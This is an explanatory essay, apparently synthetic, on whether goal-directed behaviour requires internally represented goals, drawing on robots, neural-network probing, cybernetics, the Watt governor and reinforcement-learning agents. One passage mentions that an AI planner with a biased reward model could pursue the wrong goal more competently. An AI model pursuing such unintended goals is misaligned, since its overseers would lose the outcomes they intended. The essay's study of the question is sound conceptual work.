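# Does goal-directed behaviour require internal representations of goals? Planning, habit and inference in agents

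## The question and the terms it needs

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to bring about some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. A person shows it by walking to work when the trains have stopped, and a rat shows it by finding a new route to food after an experimenter blocks the old one. Game-playing programs and AI agents often show it too. This definition does not specify what produces the behaviour, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about the answer. A natural answer is that the person, rat or program contains something that stands for the outcome, and works out which actions lead to it. Rival accounts explain the behaviour instead by learned habits, by computation that resembles planning although nobody built a planner, or by probabilistic inference. Some authors doubt that we should look for goals inside an agent at all.

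Two hypothetical robots on the Arctic ice each move one mile north every day. The pole robot holds the coordinates of the North Pole in memory. Every morning it works out where each possible move would leave it and chooses the move that leaves the shortest route to the Pole. The compass robot has a compass and a single rule, to go a mile north. After a month on flat ice, their logs are identical.

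The two robots would behave differently if a channel of open water cut across the route and ended ten miles to the east. The pole robot would turn east, and would even go south for a day if its map showed a bridge there, while the compass robot would halt at the edge. Arrival at the Pole may not distinguish them. Every direction from there is south, so the compass robot's rule no longer applies and it may stop, as the pole robot does. A more direct test is to replace the coordinates in the pole robot's memory with those of a weather station in Greenland, which would make it set off south. The same test can't be run on the compass robot because it has no such entry in its memory.

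But an engineer could give the compass robot a second rule, to head east at open water until the ice continues. The robot would then get past the channel too, and the observer would have to think of an obstacle that the engineer wrote no rule for. Trained AI systems raise the same difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that two models can give identical outputs for identical inputs and still compute them in radically different ways, one using features that carry over to new cases and the other using brittle shortcuts.

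### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A state is the situation at a given moment, such as a robot's position and the ice around it. A policy is the rule, however it is implemented, that gives the agent's action (or the probabilities of its actions) in each state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of a language model that had to find its way across a grid one square at a time, uses the standard notation, in which π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. Both robots have a policy, and on flat ice it is the same one, with π(north | s) = 1 everywhere short of the Pole.

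T describes what state follows from a given state and action in the environment. A world model is information that predicts this, and an agent's world model can be wrong. If the pole robot's map is out of date, the robot may walk into a dead end, and an observer who compares its path with the best one might conclude that it was never heading for the Pole. One reason Arghal and colleagues give for not judging by behaviour alone is that an agent can fail to reach its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about where things are.

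A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to states or events. Engineers use it to train an agent, and observers use it to describe what an agent pursues. Suppose the engineers assign −1 for each day on the ice and 0 once the robot reaches the Pole. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Three miles from the Pole, on good ice, the value is −3. If wind stops the robot on half of all days, at random, each mile takes two days on average and the value falls to −6. Values also rank actions. On good ice, going north from the three-mile mark takes one day and leaves two more, for a total of −3, while going south takes one day and leaves four more, which gives −5.

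An agent can arrive at that ranking by planning, which means working out, when it chooses, what its possible actions would lead to and comparing the results. A second robot might instead have a table in which training has left the numbers −3 and −5, and look up the higher one. This robot has a stored policy, which is behaviour that past learning or selection has fitted to an outcome and that the agent carries out without computing consequences when it chooses. No entry in the table stands for the Pole. If the engineers decided to reward arrival at the weather station instead, every number would stay the same until new experience corrected it.

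An agent trained on a reward function does not necessarily contain that function, although it is easy to assume that it does. Engineers could train a network on the reward above, and the network might learn only a habit of going north. The reward function would still describe the engineers' purpose, and might describe the robot's behaviour quite well.

### Looking inside a network

An engineer can read the coordinates directly from the pole robot's memory, but a neural network is harder to interpret. It consists of many simple units. Each one adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by strengths adjusted during training, and passes on a result. The numbers that the units produce for a particular input are the network's internal activity, and usually nobody has labelled them.

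A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Suppose a network controls the pole robot. A researcher could record the network's activity on several thousand mornings, note the true direction of the Pole each time, and fit a formula that gives the direction from the activity. If the formula also works on mornings not used in the fitting, the information is present in the activity, though the network may not use it.

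*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and its output copies the second unit. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j from the first unit without error, yet that unit has no effect on the output.

Researchers test what a network uses through causal intervention, which means changing its internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the little network, writing 100 into the first unit leaves the output at 9, but writing 100 into the middle unit changes the output to 100. Barez and colleagues describe two common versions for real networks. In one, researchers erase the information that a probe has found and see whether performance drops. If it doesn't drop, that proves little, because the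 network may hold the same information elsewhere. In the other, called activation patching, they copy activity from one run into another. For the pole robot, that would mean recording the activity from a morning when the Pole lay ahead, inserting it on a morning when the Pole lies behind, and watching whether the robot walks the wrong way.

Experiments also show a gap between the information researchers can read from a network and the information the network uses. Probes of the grid-walking language model placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true location. But when Arghal and colleagues overwrote activity in a single layer, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the intervention covered all layers at once at certain positions in the text.

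Probes can also mislead by finding information that was already plain in the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require that a world model inside a network be more than a trivial consequence of the input. If a formula as simple as the probe could extract the same information directly from the input, the network has not learned it. A robot that receives the Pole's coordinates every morning will very likely have them somewhere in its activity, so finding them there with a probe shows little about what the robot has learned.

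### A definition to test

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a position paper on the risks of advanced AI, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give a definition that can be applied to actual systems. They say a policy plans towards internally represented goals when it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they would bring about "some favored set of outcomes". Those outcomes are its goals. The pole robot meets this definition, but the compass robot does not because it predicts nothing.

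Ngo and colleagues use PlaNet, an agent that Hafner and colleagues presented in 2018, as their worked example. It has three learned parts. One estimates the current state from the agent's observations. The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the reward model predicts the reward in each state. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, and shifts its proposals towards the sequences with the highest totals. Ngo and colleagues say the agent has goals in their sense if the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, which the design alone does not guarantee.

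PlaNet's designers built the predicting and evaluating parts separately, so a researcher knows where to look for each. The definition also covers "model-free" policies, which are networks that learn by trial and error and lack these separate parts. On this account, a single network could come to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activity. The paper described how far existing networks did this as an open question, but predicted that the tendency would grow.

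The definition is looser than its name suggests. It requires predictions and favoured outcomes, but does not clearly require an internal state that stands for the outcome. A robot might predict where each move would leave it, then score those positions with a formula left over from training that does not include the Pole as a separate item. This robot seems to meet the definition as worded. A note in the paper gives a stricter version, under which the policy must decide by means of an internally represented value, reward or utility function over high-level outcomes. The paper keeps the looser version because it is hard to specify what would meet the stricter one. That is a fair reason, but the word "represented" then adds little to the definition.

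The answers matter for AI because they affect what we should expect a system to do outside its training. Ngo and colleagues observe that if a planner's reward model is biased, a better world model can make the planner pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Four positions

One position is that goal-directed behaviour requires a represented goal, an internal state that stands for an outcome, can do so when the outcome is absent, and guides action because of what it stands for. The pole robot's coordinates fit this definition because they stand for a place that may be hundreds of miles away, and changing them changes where the robot goes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, link the search for goals inside AI systems to belief-desire-intention accounts in the philosophy of action, on which an agent's reason for acting is an internal state that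 causes the action. Much of the position's appeal is that a single entry in memory explains the turn east at the channel, the detour south to the bridge and the new course after the coordinates change, whereas the compass robot would need a rule for each.

Others think a stored policy suffices. On this view, learning or natural selection has already fitted behaviour to the outcome, so nothing needs to stand for the outcome when the agent acts. The compass robot then has at most a tacit goal, which is a goal that describes a system's behaviour well although no separate internal state stands for it. Rajcic and Søgaard note that biologists explain goal-directed behaviour in bacteria and regenerating tissue without appealing to representation. They also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice, whose brains track progress through a task, and conclude that mice need not represent a goal explicitly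 to reach it. That conclusion may be premature, because progress is always towards something, and a state that tracks it might count as partly representing the goal.

On a third view, the agent does plan, but not in the way the pole robot does. It may use implicit planning, which is planning-like computation inside a trained network that was built without a planning component. It may also plan by inference. Planning as inference means choosing an action by computing which actions are probable, given that the outcome is good. A pole robot that planned this way would assume that it will reach the Pole and work out which move is probable given that assumption. If most of the ways to get there begin with a step north, it would go north. It would not need to list candidate plans and choose among them.

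On another view, a goal is a pattern that an observer attributes to a system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people may treat a system as having beliefs and goals wherever doing so explains and predicts what it does. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, because a score for it reflects how well a formal model fits a system. They give the example of a mouse that runs towards cheese, whose goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Similarly, the compass robot's log and the pole robot's log both fit "reach the Pole", "go north" and "get as far as possible from the equator" equally well. A defender of represented goals will reply that the coordinates in the pole robot's memory favour one description.

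Some of these positions exclude each other. If all goal-directed behaviour needs a represented goal, then a stored policy can never be enough, and the compass robot with its extra rule for open water is an awkward case. If only behaviour that copes with really new situations needs a represented goal, then the represented-goal and stored-policy positions can both be true, even of one animal at different moments. Implicit planning is compatible with a represented goal, since a network could develop both without a designer's help. Whether planning as inference needs a represented goal depends on whether the outcome the agent takes as given counts as one. The observer's view is compatible with any machinery, but not with the claim that the machinery alone determines which goal the agent has.

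### Three separate questions

Much of the argument conflates three questions about an agent: whether it represents a goal, whether it plans, and whether it has a world model. A few more robots show how the answers can differ for the same agent.

| Robot | Represented goal | Planning | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass robot: goes a mile north each day | No | No | No |
| Logbook robot: follows the same rule, and predicts tomorrow's position only to fill in its log | No | No | Yes |
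| Homing robot: heads straight for the coordinates in its memory, whatever lies between | Yes | No | No |
| Scoring robot: predicts where each move leads and scores the results with a formula left over from training | Tacit at most | Yes | Yes |
| Pole robot: predicts where each move leads and compares the remaining routes to the coordinates in its memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Planning requires a world model, because an agent needs predictive information to work out what its actions would lead to. None of the other answers follows from another. Perhaps surprisingly, the homing robot will change course for Greenland when someone changes its coordinates, as the pole robot does, but it will halt at open water, as the compass robot does.

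Researchers use the phrase "world model" for different things. Li and colleagues require only that a network represent the current state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands using a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it. A network could have such a floor plan without being able to predict what a left turn would do. They also do not infer a model from good performance. A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. So a researcher who recovers a floor plan from a network's activity has evidence about how the network represents its present surroundings. To establish planning, the researcher would have to show that the network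 computes what its possible moves would lead to and uses the results to choose its move.

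## What it takes to have and to represent a goal

During the Second World War, engineers built weapons that corrected their own errors, and some scientists came to think that such machines had purposes much as animals do. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth later defined purpose by what an object does, regardless of what is inside it.

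### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) begin with active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. They call active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They admit that "can interpret" is vague, and make it more precise with the idea of negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's present state and the final one controls what the object does next, so that the gap tends to close. Their example is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense, because its hands move towards no final condition, even though somebody designed the clock for a purpose.

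Feedback also explains one kind of failure. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots its target, then overshoots further on the way back, and the swings grow until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

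Later philosophers replaced feedback with two patterns that an observer can test for, plasticity and persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. A system is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome.

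A homing missile passes both tests, since it can reach its target from many starting points and turns when the target turns. So does a thermostat, which brings a room to 20 degrees from 10 or 15 and runs the heating longer if someone opens a window. But a ball in a bowl also passes, because it rolls back to the bottom from any side, however we push it. Hardly anyone would say that the ball has a goal, yet the broad definition of goal-directed behaviour also includes it.

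The 1943 paper can exclude the ball because the energy that returns it to the bottom comes from the push. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a different condition, that in a goal-directed system the disturbance and the correction are independent except for the way the system connects them. If we detach the speed governor from a steam engine, for example, any engine speed can occur with any governor position. But Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that the bowl connects the push and the ball's return in the same way, since the ball stops returning if we shatter the bowl. Bedau also imagines increasingly elaborate pendulums, with a rubber band for a string, a balloon to hang from, and an electromagnet with its own generator, but none of these additions gives the pendulum a goal.

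Bedau thinks the ball is not goal-directed because its return does nobody any good. On his view, a ball and bowl that served as an organ of balance inside an animal would be part of a goal-directed system. This fits common intuitions, but it makes the answer depend on who benefits, which tells us little about how a system works or what it will do. Tugby, in *Teleology*, raises the simpler option of accepting that the ball is goal-directed to a very small degree. The missile copes with far more kinds of disturbance than the ball does. A scale of this kind is probably enough for studying what mechanisms produce goal-directed behaviour, as long as nobody infers from a system's place on the scale that it has a goal inside it.

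Goals that are never reached cause a more serious difficulty. A missile that follows a decoy never hits the aircraft that was its target. Scientists may spend years looking for a chemical element that doesn't exist. No alternative routes lead to such an element, and no signals from it can correct the search. When a goal isn't reached, behaviour often doesn't determine what the goal was. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at an empty mousehole. The crouch is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird.

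One reply is that the cat would have pounced if a mouse had appeared. This helps, but such conditionals don't always match the animal's goal. A dog trapped in a cave might paw at the door because it wants to get out, but stay inside if somebody opened the door and it felt the freezing air. We could add "provided that its goal does not change", but that would make the definition of a goal circular. Something must also make the conditional true, presumably something about the cat, as it crouches there, that makes it ready for a mouse.

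### The argument from absent goals

That thought leads to an argument for represented goals, which has four steps:

1. Behaviour can aim at something that does not exist.
2. What does not exist cannot cause behaviour.
3. So something present in the agent must stand in for it.
4. A stand-in that guides action and can be wrong is a representation.

People have objected to every step.

When a cat waits at a hole with no mouse in it, a critic can deny that the cat is aiming at a missing mouse. On this view, the cat is crouching at a hole, which exists, and we mention a mouse only to predict what the cat would do next. This is a fair description of many animals, perhaps even of cats. It is less convincing for scientists searching for an element that may not exist, because they can say which element they are looking for and what it would weigh.

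Almost nobody thinks that an absent mouse, or a future catch, can cause a cat to crouch at a hole. Tugby notes that we can explain a thing by its outcome without backward causation. For example, a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything. The mouse's absence also doesn't rule out a causal role for earlier mice, some of which the cat may have caught at holes like this one.

The main objection to the third step is that those earlier mice could explain what the cat's behaviour is directed at without the cat representing it. Biologists often explain what a heart is for by pointing to ancestral hearts, which spread because they beat. The present heart doesn't have to represent what it is for. Learning can likewise select behaviour by its past results, but within one lifetime. The cat's crouch might then be a stored policy, directed at mice rather than birds because crouching at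 holes has brought mice in the past.

A defender will point out, correctly, that the past can affect what the cat does now only through some trace it has left in the cat. So far, this shows only that there is a trace. The defender still has to show that the trace represents the outcome, because it might be no more than a strong connection between seeing a hole and crouching, with no part that represents a mouse.

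History explains new goals less well. Nobody has ever found the element that doesn't exist, so past success in finding it can't have shaped the search for it. Past success in similar searches might have shaped it, but this explanation gets weaker the less the goal resembles earlier ones. An account based on history also implies, oddly, that an exact copy of the cat that came together by accident would have no goal, even though it would crouch and pounce just as the original does. Tugby reports that the cybernetic tradition rejected such accounts because it took goal-directedness to be a property that a system has in the present. That notion seems more useful for predicting what a system will do.

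The fourth step may be too permissive. In 1979 the philosopher Fred Adams argued that a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, and that the device responds to this representation and needs no signal from the target. This accounts for goals that are never reached. If we set the dial to 25 degrees in a room that the heater can only bring to 18, the dial still determines the thermostat's goal. Critics find it absurd to say that a thermostat represents anything, since it has no mind. They also suspect that the argument is circular, because a state can be wrong only by comparison with what it is supposed to do, and "supposed to" already assumes a purpose.

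Both complaints count against defining goals in purely mechanical terms. They matter less if we only want to know whether a particular machine has a part that determines where it is going. There may also be other ways to explain error. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat error as a lack of coordination among an agent's own patterns of perception and action, without appealing to evolution. They apply this to a well-known mistake in infants, who find a toy in one place several times and then keep reaching there after watching someone hide it in another.

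The argument makes a good case for represented goals when the goal is both absent and new. But when an animal is doing what has worked before, a stored policy remains a serious alternative explanation.

### A chess program and its queen

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that the program contained no explicit statement of this kind.

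Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the story and works out several ways in which it could be true. One uninteresting possibility is that the programmers wrote a general rule to bring out the highest-rated piece in certain situations. When the program runs, it applies the rule and builds the goal "deploy the queen". The goal is then explicit because the running system constructs it, even though it does not appear in the program's text.

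A goal is implicit if it follows from what a system represents explicitly but the system hasn't inferred it. Suppose a chess program stores the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece early and, separately, a list of ratings with the queen at the top. Until the program combines the two, bringing the queen out early is an implicit goal.

In Dennett's case the goal doesn't seem to follow from anything, which makes it a tacit goal. Cummins describes two ways this could come about. The first depends on the order in which a program does things. A chess program might consider its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest and play the first acceptable move it finds. Its designers had the middle of the game in mind, so it accepts only aggressive moves. Few early pawn or knight moves are aggressive enough, so the program regularly gets to the queen and moves it too soon.

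The second case depends on the opponents. The program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good players respond so that only the queen can defend its knights. Cummins says the goal of drawing out the queen is really the opponent's here. He compares this to directions that lead to a house but mention only turns and a parked car. The directions carry information about where the house is only in combination with the streets, and they fail when someone moves the car.

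These versions might look the same across a hundred games, but they would respond differently to changes. If we lowered the queen's rating, a program with the explicit goal of deploying its top piece would bring out a different piece. The program that works upwards from its lowest-rated piece would reach the queen sooner. The one with poor central tactics would carry on as before. Against weaker players, though, it would keep its queen at home.

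Cummins also considers a program that contains the plain instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. He argues that even this program doesn't believe it should do so, but executes the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when we pull it. The program represents the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and reasons from them, but it can't use the instruction in that way. Human skill gives a similar contrast. A novice who wants to start an appliance remembers that unplugged appliances don't start, and works out that checking the plug would be a good idea. An expert just checks the plug, and no longer needs the reasoning that linked the check to the goal. The expert is also faster and makes different mistakes.

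Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain, made a similar distinction. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he allowed that the rules for turning one thought into another could be built in, without symbols expressing them, but he held that a thought that helps cause behaviour must be explicitly represented. If Fodor is right, the early-queen thought caused none of the program's moves, however well it predicted them. Dennett was satisfied with the prediction, and took the example to show that a description of what a system thinks can be accurate even if the system contains no matching item. Cummins accepts that information nobody has written down can explain behaviour, but would not call it knowledge or belief. The three could agree about every operation in the program and still disagree about which operations count as thought. That disagreement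 does not affect the practical differences between the versions.

### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a fairly steady speed while its load and boiler pressure vary. The engine turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

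The governor became a test case because of van Gelder, whose *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998) defended the idea that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, whose states change together over time in ways that equations can describe. *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993) goes through van Gelder's earlier argument about the governor, which starts with a device that a programmer might build to do the same job. This device would measure the engine's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to turn the valve, turn it, and start again. It would need internal states that stand for the actual speed, the desired speed and the pressure. In Watt's governor, the engine, arms and valve all influence one another continuously,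 without separate steps of measuring, calculating and acting.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine, although an obvious objection is that the two go together. They go together closely only when the engine has settled, and the governor is most important when it hasn't. The influence also runs both ways, because the speed of the engine affects the angle of the arms, which affects the speed. Van Gelder thought "standing for" was too simple an idea to describe this relationship.

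Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, agrees that the governor is a good model for the mind, but argues that it does use a representation. The arms carry information about the engine's speed, and the valve uses that information. Watt added the arms because the valve had no other access to the speed. To deal with the periods when the engine hasn't settled, Bechtel draws on an analysis by a researcher named Nielsen, which starts from the equation for the motion of the arms:

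φ″ = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − rφ′

Here φ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, φ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and φ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n, g, l and r stand for gearing, gravity, the length of the arms and friction at the hinges. The first term on the right comes from the spin that throws the balls outwards, the second from gravity and the third from friction. We can rearrange the equation to find the speed:

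ω = (1/n) √[(φ″ + (g/l) sin φ + rφ′) / (cos φ sin φ)]

Suppose the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at the same rate as the engine. If the arms are steady at 45 degrees, the engine is making about 50 turns a minute, and if they are steady at 60 degrees, about 60. If the arms are at 45 degrees and still for an instant, but accelerating outwards at 5 radians per second squared, the engine is making about 59 turns a minute. From the angle alone we would wrongly infer 50, but we can calculate the exact speed at every moment from the angle and its motion together.

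This result is elegant but, like a successful probe, it doesn't show how much of the information the valve uses, and the valve certainly doesn't solve the equation. The linkage passes on the angle of the arms, which lags slightly behind the speed. That may be enough for Bechtel, since a delayed reading still counts as a reading and can be wrong. If the belt that drives the spindle slipped, the arms would sag, the valve would open and the engine would race. It is hard to describe this fault without saying that the governor was acting on a false indication of speed. Bechtel therefore seems to have the better case about whether the governor represents the current speed.

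Watt's governor doesn't store a desired speed and compare the actual speed with it, as Van Gelder's imaginary device does. In Bechtel's analysis, the governor's arms represent the engine's current speed, not a target. The speed at which the engine settles depends on the lengths of the arms, the linkage and the load. Under a heavier load, the valve has to stay further open, so the arms must hang lower, which means the engine must run a little slower. The governor therefore doesn't always restore the same speed.

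The governor seems to represent the engine's current speed and to have a tacit goal of keeping it steady, so a system can apparently represent the present state of things without representing its goal. Someone who accepts the thermostat's dial as a representation might also accept the governor's linkage, since a mechanic could adjust it to make the engine settle at a higher speed. But the same adjustment gives a different speed under each load, so it is unclear which speed the linkage would represent.

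The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a similar view of mobile robots. In his essay "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple intelligent behaviour, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, looking again whenever it needs to know something. Brooks built robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to movement without going through a central system. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander, and the third picked out distant places and headed for them, correcting for detours caused by the lowest layer. In Brooks's view, any central plan was something that observers read into the robots' behaviour.

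The first two layers support Brooks well. The third supports him less clearly, because the robot can't correct for a detour unless it keeps some record of where it was going. The record may be only a number or two, far simpler than the detailed symbolic models Brooks was attacking. But it stands for a place the robot has not reached, and it guides what the robot does next.

### Combining goals

Although tacit goals can do a lot, Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that having a separate state for a goal lets an agent combine it with other goals and with new facts. Somebody who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can combine these goals by gradually increasing the length of practice runs. If the runner then learns that stretching prevents injuries, they will add it to their routine. Experiments on outcome devaluation, which make a reward unattractive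 and check whether an animal stops working for it, rely on the same ability.

Abel and Ho illustrate why it matters whether we combine goals or the routes to them. A rat might have the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, or the goal of reaching the big cheese and a small pink one. To add distances to their example, suppose the big cheese is ten metres straight ahead, and halfway there the blue cheese lies three metres to the left and the pink one three metres to the right. The best route for each goal bends towards its small cheese and is about 11.7 metres long. If we average the two routes, the rat walks straight ahead and misses both small cheeses by three metres. If we combine the goals before looking for a route, the rat visits both small cheeses and then the big one, in about 17.7 metres.

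Combining the best policy for goal A with the best policy for goal B doesn't in general give the best policy for achieving both. In symbols, π*A ⊕ π*B ≠ π*A⊕B, where π* is the best policy for a goal and ⊕ means combining.

Averaging is a crude way to combine two routes, and a critic could say that the example is too easy. The rat might follow one route and then the other, which would get it all the cheese but make the walk longer. Or it might learn the three-cheese route by practice, like any other habit. So the example doesn't prove that an agent needs represented goals to pursue a combined goal. But an agent that relied on a separate habit for each combination would have a lot to practise, since ten small cheeses allow 1,023 selections of one or more. An agent that represented the ten cheeses, and could work out routes, would be able to handle a selection it had never encountered. Abel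 and Ho say that they don't offer the ability to combine as a necessary or sufficient condition for being a goal.

They also observe that different goal states can favour the same behaviour. In practice, aiming to eat out less is much the same as aiming to cook at home more, but the second goal is easier to plan with, because a person can start from one dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid. An observer who saw only the person's meals might never find out which goal the person had.

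### A four-part test

These cases suggest four things to check before we say that some state inside an agent is a represented goal:

1. The state is present while the agent acts, even when the outcome is absent.
2. The agent uses it, so that changing the state changes the behaviour in the way we would predict.
3. The state can be wrong.
4. We can change it without changing the agent's beliefs, and change the beliefs without changing it.

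The third needs some care, because a goal that an agent fails to reach is not false in the way that a mistaken belief is. If storms keep the pole robot from reaching the Pole, nothing is wrong with the coordinates in its memory. But if an engineer mistypes a digit, the robot will travel efficiently to an empty patch of ice, and we can say that it has the wrong destination. Saying so requires some standard to compare the state with, such as what the engineer intended, what past learning shaped the state to do, or how the state fits with the agent's other activities. A ball in a bowl has no state that could be right or wrong in this way.

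The fourth check separates an agent's goals from its beliefs. We could send the robot off course by changing its destination to Greenland or by giving it a false belief about where it is. Its next step might be the same either way. But if the robot then gets an accurate reading of its position, the one with the false belief will correct it and turn back towards the Pole, while the one with the new destination will continue to Greenland by a better route.

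| Candidate state | Present | Used | Can be wrong | Separate from beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the pole robot's memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Setting of a thermostat's dial | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the user's standard | Yes, if its temperature reading counts as a belief |
| Angle of the Watt governor's arms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: the angle is the reading of the current speed |
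| Early-queen goal of the program that tries its pieces in order | No | No | No | No |

The thermostat does surprisingly well on this test. Anyone who objects to that result can add a requirement, such as that the state must combine with other goals and new facts, as the marathon runner's goals do and the dial's setting does not. Without such a requirement, the test picks out a very basic kind of represented goal, and having one does not imply consciousness or understanding.

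The fourth check is the one that many simple animals might fail. Suppose a frog has a group of nerve cells that respond to a small moving object and trigger a strike. Their activity is present, the frog uses it, and it is wrong when the object is a pellet thrown by an experimenter. But the same activity both indicates that there is a fly and prompts the frog to strike, so we couldn't change it to alter what the frog is after without also altering what the frog detects.

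## Planning compared with habits and stored policies

An engineer can give the pole robot a new destination without changing its beliefs. Experimenters can't change a rat's goals that precisely, but they can make a food sickening to the rat without changing the lever that delivers it, and then see whether the rat still presses the lever. Psychologists have used this test for more than forty years to distinguish habits from actions that depend on an expected outcome. However, a rat can pass the test without planning.

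### Three agents at a fork

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, distinguishes several ways of choosing an action. In model-based choice, the agent works out the value of each action from a world model:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + V(s′)]

An agent that plans calculates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, by working through the future one step at a time. For each state s′ that might follow, it adds the reward there to V(s′), the value of whatever comes later, and multiplies the sum by the probability of s′. Q(s, a) is the total of these products. The agent calculates V(s′) in the same way, using the states that might follow s′.

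In model-free choice, the agent has no world model and looks up a stored number for each action, like the Arctic robot with the table of values. After acting, it moves the number part of the way towards the reward r that it received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the number changes. Researchers call these numbers cached values, and an agent that relies on them has a stored policy.

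Peter Dayan proposed an intermediate method, the successor representation, in 1993. The agent stores predictions of which states will follow an action, and keeps them apart from the rewards of those states. If M(s, a, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that it expects after taking action a in state s, with later visits usually counting for less, then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) describe someone who usually drives home from work but sometimes takes the subway to a bar. With a successor representation, this person would store how often leaving the office is followed by the car, home, the subway and the bar, but not which of these leads to which.

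Suppose we put one agent of each kind in a maze with a fork. The left path leads through a door to food A, worth 3, and the right path leads through another door to food B, worth 2. After enough practice, all three agents go left.

Food A then becomes worthless, and the agents learn this by tasting it somewhere else. The planner works out that left now leads to 0 and right to 2, so it goes right. The successor agent still predicts that going left leads to A, but it multiplies that prediction by A's new value, so it also goes right. The cached-value agent still has a value of 3 stored for left, so it goes left and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, that value falls to 1.5, and the agent goes right the next time. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would go left four times before switching.

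Now suppose that A keeps its value of 3, but the experimenter swaps the two paths beyond the doors, then places the agents at each door and lets them see where it leads. The planner already knew that the right turn leads to the right door. It combines this with what it has just seen and goes right. The successor agent still predicts food A for the left turn, because only trips that start with that turn would change the prediction. So it goes left and finds B, as does the cached-value agent.

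| Agent | What it stores | Food A becomes worthless | The paths swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Where each step leads and what each food is worth | Switches at once | Switches at once |
| Successor agent | Where each turn ends up and what each food is worth | Switches at once | Keeps going left |
| Cached-value agent | A number for each turn | Goes left once more, then switches | Keeps going left |

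After the swap, the two agents that went left may never learn to turn right. With a learning rate of 0.5, both now value the left turn at 2.5, then at 2.25 after another trip, approaching 2 with further trips. The value never falls below the 2 they expect on the right, so they won't find out that A is there unless they sometimes explore.

The successor agent has another weakness, which Musial and colleagues call a failure of policy revaluation. Suppose the right-hand path has a side room with a worthless food, C, which the agents have learned to pass by. If C's value rises to 10, the planner will head for it. The successor agent will learn the new value, but multiply it by the number of visits to C it predicts after a right turn. That number is close to zero because the agent's predictions reflect its past habits, so it will keep going left.

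An agent can therefore represent the values of outcomes without planning step by step. The successor agent's record of what A is worth meets the four-part test for a represented goal. The record is present when A is out of sight, the agent uses it, it can be wrong, and an experimenter can change it without changing the agent's predictions about the paths. But when the agent chooses, it looks up where each turn leads instead of working it out.

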